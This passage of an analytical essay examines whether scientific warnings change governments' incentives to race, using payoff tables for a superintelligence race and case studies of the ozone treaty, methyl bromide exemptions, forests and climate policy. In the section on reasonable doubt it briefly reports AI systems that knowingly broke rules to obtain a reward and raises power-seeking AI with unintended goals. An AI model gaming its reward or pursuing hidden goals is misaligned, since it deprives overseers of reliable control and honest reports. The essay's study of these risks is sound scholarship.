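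A government may discount a warning because it distrusts the source, even if it has no opinion about the finding itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 20% and a 90% chance that it is 5%, for an overall estimate of 6.5%. Honest experts would issue a warning nine times in ten if the risk were high, and one time in ten if it were low. A warning from them should raise the government's estimate to 12.5%, which is above the crossover. But if the government thinks the source is equally likely to be honest experts or people who would issue a warning whatever the evidence, its estimate should rise to only about 7.4%, which is below the crossover.

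Governments sometimes have good reason to distrust scientific advice. A rival gains if the government holds back, so the government has reason to wonder whether the rival influenced advice to do so. It may also suspect a company of exaggerating a danger to bring in rules that would burden its competitors. More evidence from the same source won't remove the suspicion, but the government's own scientists might if they independently reach the same conclusion.

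Governments can also accept science in general and use only the convenient parts. The United States supported the ozone treaty, for example, but kept seeking exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. Alexander Furnas and colleagues reported in 2025 that Democratic-controlled committees of the US Congress cited research more often than Republican-controlled ones, and that the two parties' committees mostly cited different papers. Governments can also try to stop a question from being studied, as France, Russia and Britain did in 2024 when they voted against a UN study of the effects of nuclear war.

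Organised industries can encourage all of this, because they often know more than officials and have a stake in the answer. Rendall and colleagues write that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. An industry can therefore promote a race by convincing officials that falling behind is the greater danger, without disputing any scientific finding.

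National interests can also affect the science before it reaches officials. Hickmann (2014) argues in *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics* that these interests considerably influenced how researchers produced and interpreted key findings under the ozone and climate agreements. This challenges Haas's theory, in which experts help governments identify their interests. If governments' interests partly determine what the experts conclude, agreement between a government and its scientists is weak evidence that the scientists persuaded it.

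### When only one government believes the warning

Suppose one government accepts the 20% estimate while the other still puts the chance of disaster at 5%. Each values the four combinations using its own estimate.

| Combination | Value to the doubter (5%) | Value to the believer (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only the doubter races | 0.5 | −2.6 |
| Only the believer races | −1.4 | −1.0 |
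| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |

Both governments race even though scientists have completely persuaded one of them. The doubter does better by racing, whatever the believer does. The believer would prefer mutual restraint to every other combination. But if it knows what the doubter thinks, it expects the doubter to race, so it races too and gets −1.8 instead of −2.6.

The problem grows with the number of governments that could build the technology. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting the warning, the chance that all would accept it would be 81% for two governments and 59% for five. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

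One government's doubts are not always enough to cause a race, though. The two don't have to agree about the danger, as long as both put it above the crossover. If the doubter's estimate rose from 5% to 12%, mutual restraint would be stable even though the believer still thought the danger much greater. That stability would be fragile, because a government barely past the crossover still races unless it is very sure its rival will hold back.

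The believer may also do better to hold back if each racer's system adds to the danger. In the earlier version of the example, where both racers' systems get built and each has an independent 20% chance of causing the disaster, the believer does best to hold back whatever the doubter does. On these assumptions, a government that puts the risk from each system above about 11% should stay out of a race its rival has already joined. The doubter would still race, but alone, and by the believer's estimate the chance of disaster would fall from 36% to 20%.

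A believer that can respond quickly may restrain a doubter that never changes its mind. If the believer could see when the doubter started racing and could join immediately, the doubter could not race alone for long. The doubter would in effect be choosing between mutual restraint, worth 0, and a mutual race, worth −0.45. It would hold back even at a 5% chance of disaster, unless it expected to win a mutual race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace each other for the same reason when neither can hide its progress.

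A believer can also pay a doubter to hold back. Payments between equal rivals with the same beliefs cancel out, but a difference in beliefs makes a deal possible. Suppose the believer promises the doubter 0.6 for as long as both hold back. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.6 to the doubter, who would get 0.5 from racing alone, and −0.6 to the believer, who would get −1.0 from racing alone. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 makes mutual restraint stable, although a mutual race remains an equilibrium.

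The possibility of payment also gives governments a reason to fake disbelief, so some apparent rejection of the science may be bargaining. A government that privately accepted the 20% estimate would hold back without payment if it trusted its rival to do the same. By claiming to believe the figure is only 5%, it could demand a payment of more than 0.5.

### What officials do with evidence

To test how officials respond to evidence, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (*COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*) interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators. They asked each policymaker how likely several ranges of warming by 2100 would be if countries carried out their existing pledges. They then showed the policymakers forecasts from 30 climate models for one path of future emissions and asked for new probabilities,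 assuming emissions followed that path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change their answers. Most moved only a little, so the average distance between their probabilities and the models' forecasts fell by about a fifth. Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should simply have reported the forecasts. They repeated the test with more than a hundred business students preparing for a simulated climate negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but ended closer to the forecasts, and about 25% adopted them almost exactly.

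The policymakers' caution had several possible causes. They were more confident in their first answers than the students were, and the most confident policymakers generally stayed furthest from the forecasts. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some policymakers may have doubted the emissions path that the interviewers asked them to assume, rather than the climate science. Many also had trouble with the task itself, since only 18% gave initial probabilities that added up to 100%.

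The results don't seem to show just a refusal to hear bad news. Policymakers from countries that were especially vulnerable to climate change started out more worried about warming above 4°C than those from rich countries. Yet the non-negotiators among them stayed further from the forecasts than non-negotiators from rich countries. Policymakers were also more likely to move towards the forecasts if the interviewers' chart showed every model's estimate as well as the average and the range. Better presentation might therefore overcome some of the resistance, though the fuller chart made no significant difference to the students.

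Hjort and colleagues found Brazilian officials more receptive. They asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They then offered to sell each official the result of a study of a similar programme abroad. On average, the officials were willing to give up about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Some received the result free, so that the experiment would also measure the beliefs of officials who were less keen to learn.

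On average, officials who saw a result moved about a third of the way towards it from their earlier estimate. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found no sign of confirmation bias or of a stronger response to good news, although their own estimates were imprecise. The officials were worse at telling strong evidence from weak. One study was about 11 times the size of another, so Hjort and colleagues roughly calculated that it deserved about 11 times the weight relative to an official's earlier beliefs. The officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight.

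According to Hjort and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found more bias. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, which left them too optimistic about the policies, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat danger the same way, they will accept a reassuring study more readily than an alarming one, and a small study may reassure them nearly as much as a large one.

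Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information about the performance of public and private service providers. They reported in 2019 that the politicians tended to misread the information when it conflicted with their existing attitudes. Giving the politicians more evidence made them rely more on those attitudes.

The Danish and Brazilian results may differ partly because of the subject. Privatisation divides Danish parties, whereas probably few Brazilian mayors had built a career on their views about early childhood programmes. A race between rival powers is closer to the Danish case, since officials usually have strong opinions about the rival before any scientist speaks to them. If so, the Brazilian results are a poor guide to how officials would respond to a warning about racing, and more evidence might not help much.

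Partial belief can be enough if the warnings continue. If a government that started at 5% responded to the 20% estimate as weakly as the Paris policymakers responded to the climate forecasts, its estimate would rise to about 8%. If it responded as strongly as the Brazilian officials, its estimate would reach 10%, exactly the crossover. A second independent warning of the same size would raise the more reluctant government's estimate to 10.4%. None of these experiments measured beliefs about the danger of a race, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, more warnings or more alarming ones could change the ranking of a government that is slow to learn, but not of one that ignores evidence altogether.

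### Changed beliefs and changed decisions

An official gives up nothing by changing an estimate in an interview, so Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether research changes policy. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described studies in which such letters made people more likely to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

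Between 15 and 24 months later, researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was using reminders. In the group that had not been invited, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using reminders by 10 percentage points. Since fewer than two in five of the invited mayors attended, being invited raised it by just under 4 points.

Tax officials in municipalities whose mayors attended the session came to think that the letters worked better, which suggests that the research itself made some difference. Still, some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked equally well. But a third of the uninvited municipalities already used reminders, so the idea was not obscure. The municipalities whose mayors attended also didn't become more likely to offer taxpayers financial incentives,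 as they might have if the session had merely drawn attention to unpaid taxes.

The mayors faced few of the obstacles that would confront a government in a race. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A mayor who sends them collects more tax whatever other mayors do. Mayors in their last permitted term were as likely to adopt the letters as mayors who could run again, but the letters bring in money quickly, so this is weak evidence about the effect of short terms in general. The experiment is good evidence that leaders will use research when it helps them get something they already want with little expense or controversy.

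Governments can also adopt a goal that their officials think existing pledges are unlikely to meet. The median policymaker in Bosetti and colleagues' study put the chance of keeping warming below 2°C under existing pledges at only 8%, yet the conference adopted the goal of keeping it well below 2°C. Officials may accept such a goal because they hope for stronger pledges later, or because they don't expect anyone to enforce it. The United States has reversed its position on climate agreements after changes of president, without a comparable change in the science. A government's actions therefore depend only partly on what its officials believe about a danger.

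A negotiator who privately accepts a forecast may still choose to give an interviewer an answer that fits the country's official position. Bosetti and colleagues raise this possibility but can't distinguish it from sincere disbelief. In a race the difference would matter a great deal, because a government that privately accepted a warning might respond to an offer of verified restraint, while one that disbelieved it would still want to race even if its rivals stopped.

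### The conditions under which governments listen

Supporters of Haas's theory can reply that governments do listen to experts, but only under certain conditions. Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves, in *Advanced scholarship*, argue that reliable knowledge has to be accurate and socially legitimate. An estimate of danger may be correct and still have no effect if officials see no reason to trust the people who made it. Peer review is one source of legitimacy. The UN's climate panel, for example, requires peer-reviewed sources that have been published or accepted for publication. This requirement delays the panel's use of new findings, which matters more when the technology is changing quickly.

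Legitimacy mainly helps when governments distrust the science. Some researchers who modelled environmental problems in the 1990s were frustrated that governments ignored them, and argued for including policymakers from the start. In a race, each side would probably want its own scientists involved, so that it didn't have to rely on the other's estimate of the danger. But involving them would do little to persuade a government that already believed the estimate and gave it little weight.

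Haas and colleagues also cite research in which environmental agreements with organised scientific involvement produced broader commitments and better outcomes than agreements without it. But governments may be more willing to involve scientists when they already want to cooperate. Hickmann's findings suggest that governments may also have shaped the science that later appeared to guide them. It is therefore hard to tell from comparing agreements how much of their success came from the scientists.

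Other critics think the theory leaves out politics. Dunlop, in *Epistemic Communities*, defends Haas against the charge that he treats experts as the owners of a single truth, but she agrees that he says too little about how they deal with other groups. She cites Karen Litfin's argument that scientific information often just rationalises or reinforces existing conflicts. She also discusses James Sebenius, who argues that experts gain influence by bargaining to build a winning coalition around the people who naturally agree with them. Whale scientists, for instance, lost influence over whaling policy in the 1970s, and Dunlop suggests that they may have recovered some of it by allying with environmentalists.

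Allies can make experts more powerful but less credible. One way Haas distinguishes experts from interest groups is that he expects experts to withdraw their advice or suspend judgement when data contradict their views. A government is more likely to trust scientists who behave this way. If scientists join a campaign, opponents can present them as another interest group, but if they stay out of politics, officials may find them easy to ignore. Sebenius's advice therefore helps most where officials accept the science but face pressure from industry. Where officials suspect that an interested party shaped the scientists' advice, following Sebenius could make them trust it even less.

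### When doubt is reasonable

Sceptics of superintelligence can argue that governments would be right to give the warnings little weight, since nobody has built such a system or observed how one behaves. James Fearon asks how we can constructively define something that we supposedly can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their reply shows that Fearon's point isn't a reason to think the danger is small, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

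Experts also disagree about how likely power-seeking AI is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that it would emerge by 2043. Researchers are also divided over whether people would notice in time that such a system had goals its designers never intended. Some existing systems have already knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward. This evidence makes the concern less speculative, but people can still reasonably disagree about what it implies for much more capable systems.

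Disagreement among experts doesn't justify acting as if the most reassuring ones were right. Suppose half the experts put the chance of disaster at 20% and half put it at 1%. A government that found both camps equally credible should estimate the chance at 10.5%, just above the crossover in the worked example. If it found the reassuring camp twice as credible, its estimate would be about 7.3%, and racing alone would still rank first. Reasonable governments could therefore hear the same experts and rank the outcomes differently. But if a government thought disaster bad enough to bring the crossover down to 1%, it would prefer mutual restraint even if it gave the worried camp very little credence.

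The absence of a disaster so far is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Rendall and colleagues warn that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as they think has happened with nuclear deterrence. If an AI race carried a 2% chance of disaster each year, there would be about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. A government would therefore be wrong to treat a decade without disaster as proof that the scientists were mistaken, although it could fairly conclude that the annual risk was unlikely to be as high as 30%.

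A government that dismisses superintelligence may be less dangerous than one that dismisses only the risk. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who think superintelligence is science fiction may neglect the danger of losing control, but also have less reason to attack a rival to stop its project. They should also have less interest in racing. Suppose a government thinks there is only a one in ten chance that superintelligence is possible, and puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it is. Every value in the example shrinks to a tenth, so racing alone is worth 0.05. If joining the race costs 0.15 in money and talent, the government does better to hold back, whatever its rival does.

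The government would hold back only while it doubted that superintelligence was possible. If a breakthrough removed that doubt without convincing it that superintelligence was more dangerous, the values it assigns to the outcomes would return to their original size, and it would have reason to race despite the cost. Scientists who want to prevent a race therefore have to convince governments of the danger by the time engineers convince them that superintelligence is a prize within reach.

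## Did rankings change when environmental science arrived? Ozone, forests and climate

In 1974 no government restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. By 1990 the industrialised countries had agreed to stop making them. In between, scientists had found that CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The ozone treaty is therefore the obvious example for anyone who thinks science can change how governments rank outcomes. Diplomats tried to repeat its success with climate change but achieved much less, and governments have never agreed on a binding treaty to protect forests. In these cases, racing means continuing the harmful activity, and restraint means reducing it.

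### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Three years earlier, researchers had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory speculative but promised to stop making CFCs if it proved correct.

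American consumers reacted before their government did, and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most sprays. The ban covered only about half of American CFC use, and Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, points out that this half cost the least to give up. The European Community rejected similar rules because most of its governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost. Britain was among the firmest opponents. It earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), was its largest industrial firm.

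For a few years, new evidence made the United States less willing to restrict CFCs. Some research suggested that less ozone would be lost than scientists had expected, and in 1981 DuPont and ICI stopped looking for substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks indicated that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they now knew. If they were sincere, their beliefs about the danger affected how they ranked outcomes, and reassuring evidence could reverse that ranking.

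The following year the United States asked other countries to copy its ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost the United States almost nothing. The European Community refused, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and monitoring. That year, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. An international assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. DuPont then supported an international limit, and the American government began to press for deep cuts.

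Officials in Washington were still divided in 1987. The EPA wanted cuts in CFC use, but the White House budget office doubted they were worth the cost. According to a participant whom Sunstein quotes, the breakthrough was a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's figures. By one American estimate, halving CFC use would cost $27 billion worldwide and bring the United States alone $6.4 trillion in benefits.

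Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and then halve them in two steps by the end of the 1990s. Nobody had yet proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators had agreed not to discuss it. Measurements linking the hole to chlorine came out within weeks of the signing, and a NASA panel named CFCs as the main cause in 1988. DuPont announced that year that it would phase out its remaining CFC production.

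In London in 1990, the parties agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, according to a summary by the Clinton White House. They also added two solvents to the list of controlled chemicals and set up a fund for poorer countries, which had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

Governments went from halving their use of CFCs to ending it as the evidence of harm became stronger, but substitutes also improved between 1987 and 1990. An assessment for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), written before the London meeting, warned that estimates based on existing technology might overstate the cost of giving up CFCs because alternatives were developing so quickly. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of a complete phase-out at about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world. The timing alone therefore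 can't show whether stronger evidence or better substitutes mattered more.

### Which explanation fits which country

Scholars have credited the Montreal Protocol to expert persuasion, national self-interest, DuPont's commercial plans, and the treaty's own rewards and penalties. These explanations conflict less when each is applied to the government or company it fits best.

| Who changed | Position before | Position by the early 1990s | Best explanation |
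|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ban on sprays only | complete phase-out | experts' estimates of what Americans stood to lose |
| DuPont | opposed to regulation | closing CFC plants | expected regulation and the market for substitutes |
| Britain and the European Community | opposed to deep cuts | complete phase-out | trade pressure, then substitutes and domestic science |
| China and India | outside the treaty | members | the fund and trade restrictions |

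Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) applies his theory of epistemic communities to the case, using more than 35 interviews. He finds that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and helped them make policy. In his view, the network mattered most because it influenced the United States and DuPont, whose actions changed the circumstances in which everyone else decided. So even Haas attributes much of the wider change to new payoffs, though the process began with persuasion.

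Haas's network also included some of the people whose decisions it is supposed to explain. A membership list from UCLouvain, a Belgian university, includes Molina and Rowland, as well as Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiating team, and his superior at the State Department. If the officials who made the policy count as members, the claim that the network influenced policy is partly true by definition. Haas's explanation works only if the evidence persuaded those officials to join.

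Sunstein thinks the United States acted in its own interest. On the American estimate, the worldwide cost of halving CFC use was about 0.4% of the benefit to the United States. Even if the country had paid the entire worldwide cost and received only 1% of the expected benefit, it would have received benefits worth $64 billion at a cost of $27 billion. Cutting CFC use was therefore its best choice whatever other countries did, as in a harmony game, and Sunstein concludes that the protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The government still wanted a treaty because other countries' CFCs were destroying the same ozone layer.

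This explanation also depends on scientists' work, because the $6.4 trillion came from their estimates of how CFCs affect ozone and how ozone loss affects health. Americans already wanted to avoid skin cancer. Scientists changed the government's derived preference by showing that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators could cause it, and the change was easy because the alternative was cheap.

The calculation also depended on how much officials valued people not yet born, because it counted deaths as far ahead as 2165. A benefit of $1 trillion a century away is worth about $138 billion today if officials discount the future at 2% a year, but only about $3 billion at 6%. Sunstein accepts that the relatively low rate they chose may show some altruism towards future Americans. In a response to Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and argued that the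 article's comparison downplayed important differences between ozone depletion and climate change.

DuPont's motives were more mixed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont new and better markets. A company can't easily sell an expensive substitute while its rivals sell cheap CFCs, so DuPont had reason to want a limit that applied to everyone. Gareau reports that some substitutes later earned up to ten times as much as CFCs, and that the three smallest American producers had been sold by 1989.

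But in 1987 DuPont could not be sure of those profits, since good substitutes weren't ready. Gareau thinks the company would not have accepted the treaty so easily unless its own scientists had been persuaded. The companies later said they had merely followed the science, while diplomats credited a new environmental consciousness. Maxwell and Briscoe consider both accounts oversimplified. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes an industry that first opposed a binding treaty, then supported one, and finally raced to capture the market for substitutes. Most likely, science made regulation probable, and the prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing.

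In Europe, it is harder to find a government that the evidence had persuaded by 1987. European producers dominated CFC exports and feared that the United States would block trade in CFCs if there was no treaty. The Community's decision-making also changed for a reason unrelated to ozone. Its position was drafted by a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment council, and the chair rotated every six months. According to notes to Haas's article, the committee could support stronger controls once Britain had rotated off it, so the Community's position could shift without Britain changing its view.

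American campaigners also tried to build public pressure. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, says they drew so much attention in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. He thinks public concern, which outspoken scientists helped create, did more than official assessments to bring about controls. But his press figures don't fit this very well. German newspapers ran only two reports on ozone in the weeks before the Montreal meeting, compared with eight in the *New York Times* alone, yet West Germany was already aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

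Britain changed its position mostly after signing the Montreal Protocol. A British scientific review group reported in 1987 and 1988, and Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, took up the issue. Her government hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer in March 1989. Meanwhile, ICI was developing CFC substitutes to sell. Both scientific advice and commercial interest could explain the change, and the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

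Payoffs explain why poorer countries joined the treaty much better than persuasion does. Members could not import CFCs from non-members after one year, or products containing CFCs after about four. A country outside the treaty therefore lost more trade as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 10 units by staying out but loses 1 unit of trade for every five members. With 20 members, it gains 6 by staying out, but with 80 members it loses 6. The restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined, so the decision became a stag hunt. To attract the first members, the treaty took effect as soon as eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it.

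The fund was for countries that still found membership too expensive. Governments gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both may well have accepted the science, but the money made the treaty a better deal for them even if their beliefs about ozone hadn't changed.

Scientists also influenced rankings by finding easier ways to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty's technical panels brought in engineers from industry to work out which uses could end. The panel on halons, which firefighters use, at first could not agree on a complete phase-out because the alternatives were imperfect. Users then found that they could manage existing stocks better and avoid releasing the gas unnecessarily. Halon production in industrialised countries ended around 1993, before substitutes were widely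 available and before CFC production ended. This effect of science was separate from its warnings about danger, and it occurred even where nobody had a profitable new chemical to sell.

The ban on CFC sprays is the best evidence that the American ranking changed. The United States kept the ban while Europe overtook it as the leading source of CFCs, as a government would if it preferred restraint even when its rivals showed none. But the ban cost little, and the government did not make comparable cuts in refrigeration or other uses until it had a treaty. The 1987 dispute in Washington is also informative, because officials connected an estimate of the danger to a decision before the policy was settled. However, that account comes from participants, who had reason to present the decision as rational.

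Later governments have kept to the treaty, but this is little evidence of their beliefs or values, because companies closed their CFC plants decades ago and no government would gain much by reopening them. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) says the ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, though IGSD campaigns for the treaty.

### Three kinds of knowledge, and the forests

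In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov asked why governments reached a binding agreement on ozone but not on forests. He separated three kinds of scientific knowledge about a problem: how large it is, what causes it, and what harm it does across borders. Governments knew more about the first two for forests than for ozone.

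| | Ozone in 1987 | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the problem | uncertain | fairly well known |
| Causes | not yet proven | well known |
| Harm across borders | well understood | disputed |
| Binding agreement | yes | no |

Only knowledge of cross-border harm correlated with agreement. This makes sense if governments negotiate to get something from each other. A government that knows CFCs from any country will cause skin cancer at home can estimate how much it would benefit if other countries cut their emissions. If clearing forests mainly causes erosion and floods in the country that clears them, a government benefits little from other countries' restraint and can protect its own soil without a treaty.

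Two cases can't establish this on their own, because ozone and forests differ in many other ways. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, while millions of farmers and loggers clear trees. Governments with large forests also regard them as a national resource and resent foreign interference. These differences could have prevented a forest treaty even if the cross-border harm had been clear from the start.

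Scientists now know much more about one way that clearing forests harms other countries, which is by releasing carbon that warms the climate. Governments still have not agreed on a binding forest treaty, so this knowledge has not been enough to produce one. The Rio summit of 1992 produced only a statement of principles. The United States had wanted a convention before the summit but later opposed one. A UN forum on forests has met since 2001 and adopted a non-binding agreement in 2007. Dimitrov, who took part in UN conferences for 20 years according to his Simon Fraser University profile, later used the term "empty institutions" for international bodies that governments create without the power to make or carry out policy.

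At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, more than 140 governments promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030, but making the promise didn't require them to spend anything. In 2025 Brazil launched a fund intended to pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest they keep. Payment suits the problem because a country gives up income by keeping its forest, while much of the benefit goes to others. But a farmer can earn many times $4 a year from a hectare of soybeans.

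Brazil has twice cut deforestation in its part of the Amazon without a treaty. It fell by about 80% between 2004 and 2012, rose again, and then roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, after voters replaced Jair Bolsonaro with Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva as president. Scientists' satellite images helped officials find illegal clearing, but the state's ranking appears to have changed most recently because different people were in charge, and the next election could change it back.

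Cross-border knowledge may therefore be necessary for a treaty that imposes real costs, but it hasn't been enough. The ozone treaty offers an even closer comparison, because one government faced the same kind of harm twice and behaved quite differently the second time.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone. In the early 1990s, scientists calculated that, under some conditions, every 10% cut in emissions could do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, nearly 40% of the world total. About half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

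At first, the American government behaved as it had over CFCs. Its clean-air law would have required it to phase out methyl bromide by 2000, and in 1992 it proposed the same deadline for all industrialised countries. France and Israel, which had large producers, resisted. The parties initially agreed only to freeze production and use, and later set a 2005 deadline for industrialised countries.

As the deadline approached, the United States became the main obstacle. Gareau reports that in 2003 it threatened to leave the treaty. It then sought large exemptions for its growers, arguing that the alternatives would not work for them. In *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008), Gareau replies that similar growers elsewhere were using those alternatives successfully. American exemptions were almost 10,000 tonnes in 2005, about two-fifths of what the country had used in 1991.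 They still exceeded 5,000 tonnes in 2007, when the European Union's were close to 700.

The treaty's rules had changed to allow this. CFCs could be exempted only for uses essential to health, safety or the functioning of society, such as asthma inhalers, whereas an exemption for methyl bromide could depend on whether a ban would disrupt the market for its users. Companies that made methyl bromide had representatives on the technical committee that judged the alternatives, and the committee's members disagreed about whether those alternatives were practical.

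The governments, scientific panels and trade restrictions were largely the same for methyl bromide as for CFCs, and thinner ozone would still cause skin cancer. But the likely winners and losers had changed. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, while strawberry growers saw only higher costs and more foreign competition. The science was also less decisive, because the oceans and other natural sources emit methyl bromide too, and the CFC phase-out had already dealt with most of the danger. Even so, the case suggests that the American government's concern about ozone in 1987 was not strong enough to outweigh the interests of a well-organised industry with no profitable alternative.

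Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, write that cases such as methyl bromide were eventually corrected. They credit much of the protocol's success to starting with modest limits and tightening them as knowledge improved. This approach may also help explain why uncertainty did less damage than it did in the threshold experiments. Governments could return every few years to lower the limit, so they did not have to guess the safe level correctly in 1987.

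### Climate change

From their experience with ozone, scientists and diplomats concluded that climate negotiations also needed a single international scientific assessment. In the early 1980s six different bodies had published assessments of the ozone problem, and opponents of regulation exploited the differences between them. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, persuaded researchers to write a single international report instead. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to do the same for climate. Grundmann thinks this was the wrong lesson. In his view, public pressure had led governments to act on ozone, and experts who concentrate on reaching a consensus are poorly placed to create that pressure.

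By 2000 the United States and the European Union both accepted that people were warming the climate and that emissions had to fall, but their talks in The Hague that year still collapsed over how to make the cuts and how much they would cost. President Clinton had called the science "clear and compelling" in 1997. In the same year the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Knowing the danger did not make the Kyoto Protocol attractive to the American government.

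Sunstein explains this the same way he explains American support for the ozone treaty. Prominent analyses suggested that the United States would pay far more under Kyoto than it would gain. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain opposed the American position in both cases, resisting limits on CFCs but supporting limits on greenhouse gases. Britain's positions are also consistent with its costs. Grundmann points out that Britain and Germany had already made large emissions cuts mainly by luck, because Britain was closing its coal mines and East German industry had collapsed. Those cuts are therefore weak evidence of how either government ranked outcomes.

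Since then, American policy has changed more with elections than with evidence. The United States joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target, left in 2020, and rejoined in 2021. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered another withdrawal, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country out of the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention, which earlier Republican presidents had not left.

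The following month, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had been the legal basis for many of its emissions limits. Its draft had disputed some of the science, but the final decision rested on the argument that the law did not allow the agency to regulate vehicle emissions on the basis of their effect on the global climate. The government could therefore drop the policy without winning the scientific argument.

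Trump has also rejected the science openly, telling the UN in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". No available private records show whether he believes this. But scientists were growing more confident about the danger throughout, so the reversals seem to have happened because leaders with different beliefs and values took office. The climate negotiators whom interviewers showed new forecasts hardly revised their own views, whereas a new president can discard a predecessor's views entirely.

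The European Union provides better evidence of a changed ranking. It kept to its Kyoto target after the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, and its power stations and factories have had to pay for their emissions since 2005, so it accepted a cost even though a major rival did not reciprocate. By 2023 its emissions were about 37% below their 1990 level, though part of the fall came from cheaper technology and from industry moving abroad. In 2026 the EU also began charging importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and some other goods. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, the charge protects members' industries and gives other countries more reason to limit their own pollution.

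Cheaper clean energy may have changed more governments' choices than the IPCC has. In the earlier example of 100 countries, a country that holds back loses 10 units and spares itself only 1 unit of harm. Engineers could make restraint worthwhile by reducing that loss to below 1, even if nobody revised their view of the danger. Something like this has happened with electricity, where the cost of power from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. In most places, new wind and solar plants are now cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants.

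China's position has changed along with these costs. It accepted no limits under Kyoto, but in September 2025 it announced that by 2035 it would cut its emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak. By then it made more than 80% of the world's solar panels and had much to gain from other countries' restraint, as DuPont once did. Its ranking of energy policies has changed, but its commercial interest would explain that even if climate science had not influenced its leaders.

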